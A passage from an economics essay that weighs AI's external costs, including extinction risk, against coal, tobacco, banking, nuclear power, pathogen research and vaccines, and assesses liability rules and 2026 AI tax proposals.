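Some projects, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilization, would do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would let governments spend as much on such projects as citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually.

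This is a strong argument for taking cheap precautions alongside development, but it does not show that society should give up gains as large as the 31 million lives that might be lost in a year's delay.

### Why catastrophes cannot be valued one at a time

Even if each precaution is worth its cost on its own, paying for all of them may be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, give an example with two disasters, each of which will halve future consumption unless people pay to prevent it. People would give up 33 percent of their consumption to avert one disaster if it were the only threat. If they also faced the other, they would give up 40 percent to avert the first, because they would expect to be poorer and so would value the consumption they saved more. But they would give up only 60 percent to avert both, rather than 80, because each further sacrifice hurts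 more.

If averting each disaster costs 35 percent of consumption, each project passes the usual test on its own, but people do best by averting only one. After they pay for the first project, the second is worth 33 percent of what they have left.

Martin and Pindyck also apply the method to seven dangers, including a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism and climate change. If people are strongly averse to risk, the values of averting each danger separately add up to 91 percent of consumption, but averting all seven together is worth only 44 percent. Which dangers society should avert also depends on people's aversion to risk. Society should avert bioterrorism but not a climate catastrophe if that aversion is moderate, and the reverse if it is strong. Martin and Pindyck describe the inputs as largely illustrative.

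For the same reason, nobody should add Jones's 15.8 percent of GDP for AI safety to similar figures for pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction also differs from the disasters in this model because people can go extinct only once. If there is a 20 percent chance that something else kills everyone first, preventing extinction from AI saves 20 percent fewer lives on average.

### The dismal theorem and very small probabilities

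In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that a benefit-cost analysis of a catastrophe may have no finite answer, a result known as the dismal theorem. By Jones's formula, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time people's consumption halves. If each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before, the worst cases add little to the dollar's expected value. If each is half as likely, it adds twice as much as the last, and the expected value has no limit. Society should then give up almost everything to have slightly more in the worst case. Weitzman argued that such slowly shrinking probabilities, called "fat tails", arise naturally when people have little data about extreme events.

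William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Robert Pindyck has pointed out that a ceiling on that value makes the answer finite. But the answer then depends on the ceiling. In the example, raising the ceiling from ten halvings to twenty makes the total about a thousand times larger. Estimates that give each life a fixed value, as Jones's does, avoid this problem.

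*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) treats ruin as an infinite loss that no gain can balance. By that rule, a one-in-a-trillion risk of ruin is as unacceptable as a one-in-ten risk. The rule also fails if both choices carry some risk of ruin. For example, building AI might end humanity, but so might a pandemic that AI would have stopped.

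A strict numerical limit has a different weakness, which is that it can rule out experiments whose benefits outweigh their risks. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses holding physics experiments to a yearly extinction risk far below 1 in 10¹⁵. If 8 billion lives are valued at $10 million each, even a risk of 1 in 10¹⁵ has an expected cost of only $80 a year, so almost any useful experiment would justify it. The paper accepts that benefit-cost analysis might make the limit look too strict, and adds that benefits can make a risk worth taking but cannot make it negligible.

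Many people object to letting tiny probabilities of vast losses decide everything. Some would ignore any probability below a threshold, but that would miss small risks that add up. If the threshold were one in a million, a thousand companies could each add slightly less than that and together create a risk of almost 1 in 1,000. A better objection to relying on tiny probabilities is that they are usually guesses, which can easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. This is a good reason to distrust a claim that one grant lowers extinction risk by 1 in 10 billion, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger from AI as a whole, which many experts put at several percent.

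### Slower adoption while people learn

People can reverse some mistakes, such as a bad tax, but not others. When a choice may be irreversible and more information is coming, waiting has value because it lets people use that information before they choose.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a new technology that raises growth but has a 20 percent chance of proving disastrous. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming, from 20 percent at the start to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40.

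The best plan is to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology's output grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because the possible damage grows with its abilities, and a short delay gives up little compared with the large gains still to come. But if the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

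Companies adopt too soon because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman calculate the tax that would correct this:

tax as a share of output = chance of disaster × yearly arrival rate × chance of being unable to go back × damage to others / (discount rate − growth rate)

If the damage to others equals the industry's output, the tax starts at 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 1 / (4% − 2.6%), or 36 percent. If growth were 3.8 percent instead of 2.6 percent, the tax would start at 250 percent, because damage that grows almost as fast as the discount rate hardly shrinks in present value. Because the tax is so sensitive to the growth rate, the general case for caution is more convincing than any exact tax or timetable.

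The model also assumes that people learn about the harms at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they learn mainly from use, trying the technology in a few safer industries could be better than a general delay. This would fit another of Acemoglu and Lensman's proposals, to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a set date and let the others choose whether to use it.

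### Faster growth to leave a dangerous period

Halting technological progress can also be dangerous. With a constant 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, humanity has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years and almost no chance of surviving 10,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster progress can therefore lower the total risk. At that annual rate, the total risk is about 10 percent if the danger lasts 100 years, but about 5 percent if technology advances twice as fast and the danger ends after 50.

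In one model, the danger of extinction can fade as people get richer, because they have less need for extra consumption and more to lose, so they spend more on safety. In one simulation, humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-term survival, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

How faster progress affects the total risk depends on where the danger comes from. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the risk of having dangerous technology from the risk of introducing it. If each new technology carries a fixed one-time risk, introducing it sooner does not change the total risk. If introducing several at once makes each more dangerous, faster progress can raise the total. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may be high.

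They also assume that governments choose safety policy well, and say their results are no argument against regulating risky technologies. Their main result concerns progress that speeds up everything equally. A government can instead speed up vaccines and slow down work that makes pathogens easier to engineer. The result is therefore compatible with Acemoglu and Lensman's advice, since society can adopt one dangerous technology slowly while the rest of the economy grows.

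*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development that lets safety research continue. During the pause, new abilities add no danger, and the danger from existing systems falls as researchers learn more. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. Without a pause, the assumed chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, and most of the danger comes in the last three months. A year's pause just before those months would lower the chance to about 51 percent, plus whatever danger existing systems pose during the pause. The benefit comes from the research, so a pause that also stopped safety work would achieve much less.

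### Gains and dangers that arrive together

AI's effects on health, growth, jobs and catastrophe depend on the same abilities, so estimating them separately and then adding them up can be misleading. An AI system that can plan experiments and design a vaccine may also be able to help someone design a pathogen.

The gains and risks of AI should be compared at the same rate of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 2 percent risk for slow progress and a 10 percent risk for rapid progress. The cures that Amodei expects from very powerful AI should therefore be weighed against the 10 percent risk, and the modest gains of today's medical AI against the 2 percent risk.

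Even consistent averages can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose AI is equally likely to be modest or powerful:

| | Gains | Expected loss from catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest AI | $10 trillion | $4 trillion | +$6 trillion |
| Powerful AI | $60 trillion | $80 trillion | −$20 trillion |
| Average | $35 trillion | $42 trillion | −$7 trillion |

The best policy in this example is to allow modest AI and hold back powerful AI until it is safer, even though the average makes AI look worse than no AI. If safety research halved the expected loss from powerful AI, the total for powerful AI would rise to +$20 trillion, making it the better choice. Measures that reduce the danger without slowing useful work, such as screening DNA orders, are valuable partly because they let society accept more of the gains.

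## How AI compares with coal, tobacco, banking, nuclear power and medicines

Older industries have also harmed or helped people who never bought their products, and most now pay for at least part of the harm. The table compares AI with them. The damage ratios divide yearly external cost by value added, except in the two AI rows, which use revenue because nobody has published value added for AI companies. The rows cover different years and places and use different methods, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

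| Industry | External cost or benefit per year | Damage ratio | Worst case | What the industry pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal-fired power, US, 2002 | $53 billion cost, without carbon | 2.2 (range 0.8 to 5.6) | Severe climate change | Pollution controls, but little for the emissions that remain |
| Fossil fuels, world, 2024 | $6.7 trillion cost that prices leave out | No estimate | Severe climate change | Fuel taxes, usually below the damage |
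| Tobacco, world | 1.6 million deaths of non-smokers, or $16 trillion at US values | No estimate | Much like any other year | Cigarette taxes and a US legal settlement |
| Banking, world | Over $1.5 trillion cost, averaged over 20 years | No estimate | $60 trillion to $200 trillion per crisis | Capital rules |
| Nuclear accidents, US | Very small so far | Near zero so far | $90 billion or more | Insurance, with liability limited to about $16.3 billion for a one-reactor accident |
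| Risky pathogen research, one laboratory | Disputed: from almost nothing to $14 trillion | From near zero to many thousands | A pandemic that kills over a billion people | Safety rules, but nothing for the remaining risk |
| Childhood vaccines, US | About $125 billion benefit | Not applicable | Rare severe reactions | A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease |
| Data centers, US, 2025 | $24.6 billion cost | 0.05, or 0.01 without carbon | Severe climate change | Power prices that omit most of the damage |
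| AI, measured harms only | About $4.6 billion cost | 0.04 | Not included | Ordinary taxes and liability |
| AI, with a 1 percent chance of extinction over ten years | $3.4 trillion cost to Americans alone | 31 | Extinction | Nothing for this risk |

### Coal and a fair comparison with data centers

Muller and colleagues found that US coal plants did $53.4 billion of damage in 2002, or 2.2 times their value added. The ratio falls to 0.8 if a life is worth $2 million instead of $6 million. It rises to 5.6 if every death counts for the full $6 million, because the main estimate gives less weight to the deaths of old people, who are most likely to die from polluted air. The ratio was much lower for whole sectors, at 0.38 for agriculture and forestry and 0.34 for utilities.

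These ratios leave out carbon dioxide, which makes up 80 percent of the damage in Muller's study of data centers. Without carbon, the ratio for data centers is closer to 1 percent than to 5 percent. Muller also counts every death in full, at $10 million, which is roughly $6 million in the 2000 prices that the coal study uses. The comparable coal ratio is therefore 5.6.

Adding carbon to the coal figure would also make the comparison fair. Muller and colleagues did this at about $7 per ton of carbon dioxide, which raised the main ratio from 2.2 to 2.8. For data centers, Muller uses $190 a ton, or about $100 in 2000 prices. At that price, coal's 2 billion tons would add more than $200 billion of damage and raise its ratio to about 14, compared with 0.05 for data centers.

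Coal's ratio is probably lower now, because sulfur dioxide caused nearly nine-tenths of the damage and US plants have cut their sulfur emissions sharply since 2002. The 2011 accounts attribute pollution to whoever burns the fuel, so they show almost no damage from the information sector. Muller attributes it to the data centers that use the power, so adding the two figures would count some of the pollution twice.

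Waste incinerators (6.7) and sewage plants (4.7) had higher ratios than coal. Muller and colleagues suggest that these plants charge less than their services are worth to the public. Revenue could similarly understate the value of AI, since many people use chatbots for free.

Coal plants paid for part of the harm by installing cleaner equipment, but the government gave them sulfur permits for free and issued too many. Muller and colleagues estimate that efficient limits would have cut the damage by more than 80 percent.

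The rest of the world also undercharges for pollution. *Underpriced and Overused*, an International Monetary Fund study (Black, Celniak and colleagues, 2025), put the unpriced costs of fossil fuels at $6.7 trillion in 2024, or 5.8 percent of world GDP. Governments spent another $725 billion holding fuel prices below the cost of supply. According to the IMF's *Fossil Fuel Subsidies*, air pollution accounts for 39 percent of the combined total and climate change for 32 percent. Most of the rest is traffic congestion, road accidents and direct subsidies.

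Charging the full cost would prevent 1.1 million deaths from air pollution in 2035 and cut carbon emissions by 46 percent, but Black and colleagues consider this politically difficult. Economists have measured pollution better than any other external cost, yet governments still charge polluters far less than the damage costs. Even a good estimate of AI's external costs would not guarantee that anyone pays them.

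### What smokers cost other people

Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, including over 1.6 million non-smokers killed by second-hand smoke, according to WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026). At $10 million each, the non-smokers' deaths come to $16 trillion. If the value of a life were proportional to income, the total would be about $2.5 trillion, because average world income is about a sixth of the US level. The smaller figure is more comparable with the IMF's estimate, which also values lives lower in poorer countries.

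Campaigners often quote totals for the cost of smoking that include smokers' own losses. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *The Toll of Tobacco Around the World* puts the economic damage at $1.85 trillion a year. In England, smoking costs £44.8 billion a year and tobacco duty raises about £7.5 billion, according to ASH's *Facts At A Glance* (2026). Neither cost total measures external cost, because much of each is smokers' own lost earnings.

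Duke University's *Smoking's Real Cost Reaches $40 Per Pack Over Lifetime, Duke Study Concludes* (2004) reports that health economists at the university found that $33 of the cost of each pack fell on the smoker, $5.44 on the smoker's family and $1.44 on everyone else. The last figure is small because smokers who die early collect less from pensions and Medicare. Cigarette taxes in many states already covered the $1.44, but fell well short of $6.88, the external cost if the family's share is included.

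The standard definition may also count too much of the smoker's loss as a free choice. More than 60 percent of smokers in WHO surveys intended to quit. That is a reason to tax tobacco more heavily than its external cost alone justifies. WHO recommends that taxes make up at least 75 percent of the retail price, but only 41 countries, with 12 percent of the world's people, tax that much.

In the United States, tobacco companies also pay because of lawsuits. Smokers who sued lost for decades, partly because juries thought they had chosen the risk. States then sued to recover what they had spent on treating smokers, and in 1998 the largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 of them about $206 billion over 25 years. The payments rise and fall with the number of cigarettes sold, so the settlement works much like a tax. By 2004, states were spending most of the money on things other than helping people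 quit, such as closing budget deficits.

### Banks that could not pay for a crisis

A bank that takes large risks keeps the profit in good years, but if its failure sets off a crisis, people who never dealt with it lose their jobs. Haldane (2010), in *The $100 billion question*, tried to estimate what banks would owe for this. Haldane, then a director of the Bank of England, started from the roughly $4 trillion of world output lost in 2009. If the world never made up the loss, and the loss grew with the economy at 3 percent a year, its present value at a 5 percent discount rate would be:

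$4 trillion / (5% − 3%) = $200 trillion

If only a quarter of the loss were permanent, the cost would be about $60 trillion. To cover one such crisis every 20 years, banks would have to pay more than $1.5 trillion a year, but the world's largest banks had a combined market value of only $1.2 trillion. To repay just the $100 billion that US taxpayers were expected to lose on bailouts, US banks would have had to pay less than $5 billion a year.

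The larger figure probably overstates the banks' share, because borrowers and regulators also made mistakes. But even a much smaller charge would have been more than the banks could pay. Governments have therefore relied more on rules that make a crisis less likely.

Capital rules are the main example. Suppose a bank lends $100 billion and loses $6 billion of it. If its shareholders have put in $4 billion, they lose all of it, and depositors, other lenders or the government bear the remaining $2 billion. If the rules require shareholders to put in $10 billion, they bear the whole loss and have more reason to avoid it. Haldane regards these rules as a form of tax, because they make it more expensive to run a bank that could endanger others.

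Governments can also forbid risky activities. In 1933, after thousands of US banks had failed, Congress barred ordinary banks from most securities dealing. It repealed the ban in 1999, after banks and politicians had come to see it as too costly. The three largest US banks held 10 percent of all bank assets in 1990 and 40 percent by 2007. Restrictions on AI could also weaken if a long period without a disaster made their drawbacks more visible than their benefits.

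### Nuclear accidents and the limit on liability

US reactor owners pay for the risk of accidents through insurance. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage companies to build reactors by limiting what they would owe after an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains where the money would come from:

- Each site carries $500 million of private insurance.
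- If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total.
- A surcharge of 5 percent can raise the total, including the insurance, to $16.3 billion.
- Congress decides whether anyone pays for damage beyond that.

Insurance for a reactor site costs about $1.5 million a year on average, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. After a severe release of radiation, owners give up most of their legal defenses, so victims can claim compensation more easily. Because owners share the payments for an accident, each has a reason to care how safely the others run their reactors.

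The system has never faced a large accident. Three Mile Island, the worst in US history, cost insurers about $71 million. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. If a US accident involved three reactors, as Fukushima did, the liability limit would be $47.8 billion, so damage on Fukushima's scale would leave at least $42 billion uncovered. If the chance of such an accident were 1 in 1,000 a year, the limit would be worth $42 million a year to the industry, or about $450,000 per reactor. The limit is a subsidy, as critics say, but a small one under that assumption.

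Japanese law set no limit on what Fukushima's owner, TEPCO, had to pay, but the company could not pay the full amount. Claims Journal (2022) reports that TEPCO put the total cost, including decades of cleanup, at 22 trillion yen ($150 billion). By April 2022 the government had lent TEPCO 10.2 trillion yen without interest.

### Pathogen research and vaccines

Some laboratories alter viruses to learn which changes could let them spread among people. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that such work on dangerous flu viruses has a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory per year. They put the average toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. At $10 million per death, that is $20 billion to $14 trillion. Even the low figure is thousands of times what such a laboratory spends in a year.

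Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had done such experiments, replied that his laboratory's precautions put the yearly chance below one in a billion. As with AI, no past disaster of this kind can settle the argument. Laboratories must follow safety rules, and the US government stopped funding some of the work from 2014 to 2017, but nobody charges them for the risk that remains. Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have proposed requiring them to buy insurance. A laboratory that could prove it was safe would then pay less, so the people who want to do the research would bear the burden of settling the dispute.

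Vaccines have the opposite problem, a large benefit that their makers cannot charge for. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated in 2024 that routine vaccination will prevent about 1.1 million deaths among Americans born between 1994 and 2023, or 38,000 for each year of births. Preventing those 38,000 deaths is worth $380 billion. If a third of that benefit comes from preventing infections in other people, the external benefit is about $125 billion.

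In the 1980s, lawsuits over rare injuries drove several companies out of the US vaccine market. Congress responded in 1986 with a public fund that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove negligence. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the fund. Under full liability, companies would have paid for all the harm their vaccines did but earned nothing from much of the good, so too few companies might have made vaccines.

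The law limits vaccine makers' liability only for products that have passed clinical trials, whereas AI companies can release a new model without passing any comparable test. This difference weakens the argument for limiting AI developers' liability because of the large external benefits AI might bring in medicine. Since 1938, after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people, US law has required companies to show that new drugs are safe, and since 1962 to show that they work. Medicine makers therefore pay for much of their risk before they sell anything, by running the trials.

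### The damage ratio for AI

AI's measured external costs are small. Its share of data center pollution costs about $3.7 billion a year, and Americans reported $0.9 billion of losses in fraud complaints that mention AI. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion. At that rate their combined revenue would be $108 billion a year, and the measured harm equals about 4 percent of that. The harm figure includes harm from other companies, so the ratio for the whole AI industry would be lower.

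Job losses could raise the ratio a great deal. If AI displaced a million mid-career workers in one year while the economy was otherwise healthy, the layoffs would eventually cost taxpayers about $41 billion. Counting the full cost in the year of the layoffs would bring the ratio to 42 percent, slightly above agriculture's.

A risk of extinction changes the result completely. If there is a 1 percent chance over ten years that AI kills everyone, the expected loss to Americans alone is:

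340 million people × $10 million × 1% / 10 years = $3.4 trillion a year

This is 31 times the two companies' revenue. The next table shows how small the risk would have to be for AI to resemble other industries.

| Chance of extinction over ten years | Expected loss to Americans per year | Ratio to revenue | Similar to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | $34 billion | 0.3 | US utilities or agriculture |
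| 0.07 percent | $238 billion | 2.2 | Coal, main estimate |
| About 0.18 percent | $605 billion | 5.6 | Coal, highest estimate |
| 1 percent | $3.4 trillion | 31 | No industry in the 2011 accounts |

AI therefore matches coal's highest ratio if the risk of extinction is about 0.2 percent, or 1 in 500, over ten years. Serious estimates fall both above and below that level. The middle estimate, a 3 percent chance of extinction or permanent loss of control by 2100, comes to about 0.2 percent per decade if extinction makes up half of that chance. The low and high estimates, 0.1 and 20 percent, would give AI ratios of about 0.2 and more than 40.

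The comparison with coal is rough because it uses AI companies' revenue rather than their value added, and they spend much of that revenue on computing power bought from others. If their value added is 30 percent of revenue, AI matches coal's highest ratio at a risk of only 0.05 percent. The comparison also covers only two companies, not the whole industry. Dividing instead by the $544 billion in value added by all US data centers, which includes much besides AI, raises the risk at which AI matches coal to 0.9 percent.

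The ratio also compares a risk from future systems with the income from present ones. If revenue doubled next year, the ratio would halve even if the risk stayed the same. The loss covers only Americans, while the revenue comes from customers in many countries. Counting everyone in the world at the same value per life would lower the matching risk to less than 0.01 percent.

AI differs from coal most in the evidence for its harms. Coal smoke kills people every year, and researchers can check their estimates against death rates in cleaner and dirtier places. An AI catastrophe may never happen, so a ratio of 5.6 for AI is much less certain than the same ratio for coal. As with coal, a high ratio would mean that companies have far too little reason to reduce the risk, not that society should close the industry.

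### What AI companies pay now

Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable but received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. The federal corporate tax rate is 21 percent, but Ramzanali cites effective rates of 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 3.6 percent for Meta, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon.

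Not all of the $75 billion relates to AI, and part of it is only delayed tax, because a company that deducts the whole cost of a data center in the first year has less to deduct later. Ramzanali also writes that AI has almost certainly cost the government more than it has contributed. That conclusion counts decades of public research spending, which also paid for work unrelated to AI, and it requires an estimate of the income tax that AI companies' employees and investors pay.

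Corporate income tax does not charge companies for harming others. A profitable company pays it even if it uses clean power and tests carefully, while a reckless company that loses money does not. AI companies pay for external harm mainly when a court or regulator holds them responsible for damage already done.

### When the damage exceeds what a company owns

Liability works well for moderate harms. If an AI agent does $5 million of damage and its developer has to pay, the developer will spend up to $5 million to prevent the next such incident. The incentive weakens once the damage exceeds what the company owns. A company with $100 billion of assets would bear at most a tenth of the cost of a $1 trillion epidemic, so it would spend too little on preventing one.

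Economists call such a company judgment-proof. TEPCO's case shows that removing the legal limit on liability does not solve the problem. Compulsory insurance can help, because an insurer may demand precautions and charge careless companies more. But each nuclear site carries only $500 million of insurance, the most that the US market offers, and even the nuclear industry's whole pool would cover less than 2 percent of a $1 trillion epidemic.

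A shared pool could still be useful for smaller disasters. If ten AI companies each had to contribute up to $10 billion after an accident, together they could cover $50 billion in damage from a cyberattack, and each would have a reason to report a rival's carelessness. They would also have a reason to help one another hide incidents, so the pool would need independent inspectors.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra for near misses. Suppose a certain kind of failure causes 100 minor incidents for every $1 trillion disaster. A court could then add $10 billion to the damages for each minor incident, so the company would pay for the full risk while it still had the money. But the court has to know the ratio of minor incidents to disasters. If the true number is 10,000, the correct charge is $100 million, and charging $10 billion could destroy a useful company.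 Large penalties also give companies more reason to hide incidents.

### The tax proposals of 2026

A tax can cover damage that courts would miss, because it does not depend on proving who harmed whom. Ramzanali's 34 options include charges on electricity, emissions, chips, data, tokens and layoffs. Faivre and Cen describe several proposals from politicians and AI companies. The last column shows how each would affect companies' decisions.

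| Proposal | What it would do | Effect on external harm |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's data center electricity tax, which lawmakers have approved | Charge for the power that data centers use | Less power use, but no reward for cleaner power |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Take a one-time tax in shares from large AI companies for a public fund | Little, because the tax does not depend on what companies do next |
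| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Use technology companies' contributions to support workers, infrastructure and environmental repair | Pays for some harm; prevention depends on how companies contribute |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren's AI tax | Tax AI, with attention to data centers' energy use | Depends on whether it taxes energy, emissions or income |
| The American Equity Fund, an idea from OpenAI's Sam Altman | Give the public a share in the gains from owning AI | Little, because it mainly redistributes income |

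An emissions tax would work better than an electricity tax. Suppose a data center could switch from power that does $150 of damage per megawatt hour to power that does none, at an extra cost of $30 per megawatt hour. An electricity tax charges the same for both, so it gives the company no reason to switch. With an emissions tax equal to the damage, switching would save the company $120 per megawatt hour. The tax would also be simple to apply to companies that run their own gas turbines, because the government could measure the turbines' emissions.

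The funds proposed by Sanders and Altman are meant instead to share the gains from AI more widely, which may be worth doing even if it prevents no harm. But a government that owned a large stake in AI companies would lose money if it restricted them, so it might regulate them less strictly. An automation tax would change what companies do, but it would help only if AI replaces workers who cannot easily find other jobs.

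Faivre and Cen note that the US Senate can pass taxes by a simple majority through a process called budget reconciliation, while most other laws need 60 of its 100 votes. Ramzanali cites polls that show majority support for taxing AI, although advocacy groups ran some of them. But a state that taxes data centers may drive them to another state. That can reduce local air pollution, but carbon does the same damage wherever companies emit it. Faivre and Cen also consider taxes a poor remedy for discrimination and lost privacy, because they think a company should not be able to buy permission to violate people's rights.

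No tax could realistically cover the full risk of catastrophe. If the chance of extinction over ten years is 0.2 percent, the correct tax for the risk to Americans alone would be about $680 billion a year, six times what Anthropic and OpenAI earn. Like Haldane's levy on banks, a tax that large would put the companies out of business rather than correct their behavior.

Haldane draws on the economist Martin Weitzman's rule for choosing between taxes and limits. A tax fixes the price of doing harm but leaves the amount uncertain, while a limit does the reverse. Taxes are better when a slightly wrong amount does little damage but too strict a limit would be very expensive. This is the case for data center pollution, since one more ton of carbon does about as much harm as the last. Limits are better when damage rises steeply past some point, as it does when a model gains the ability to design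 a pathogen. Required tests and limits on release therefore make more sense there than a price.

A small tax could still pay for those tests. US nuclear operators fund nearly all of their regulator's budget through fees. A 1 percent tax on the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI would raise about $1.1 billion a year, somewhat more than the nuclear regulator spends.
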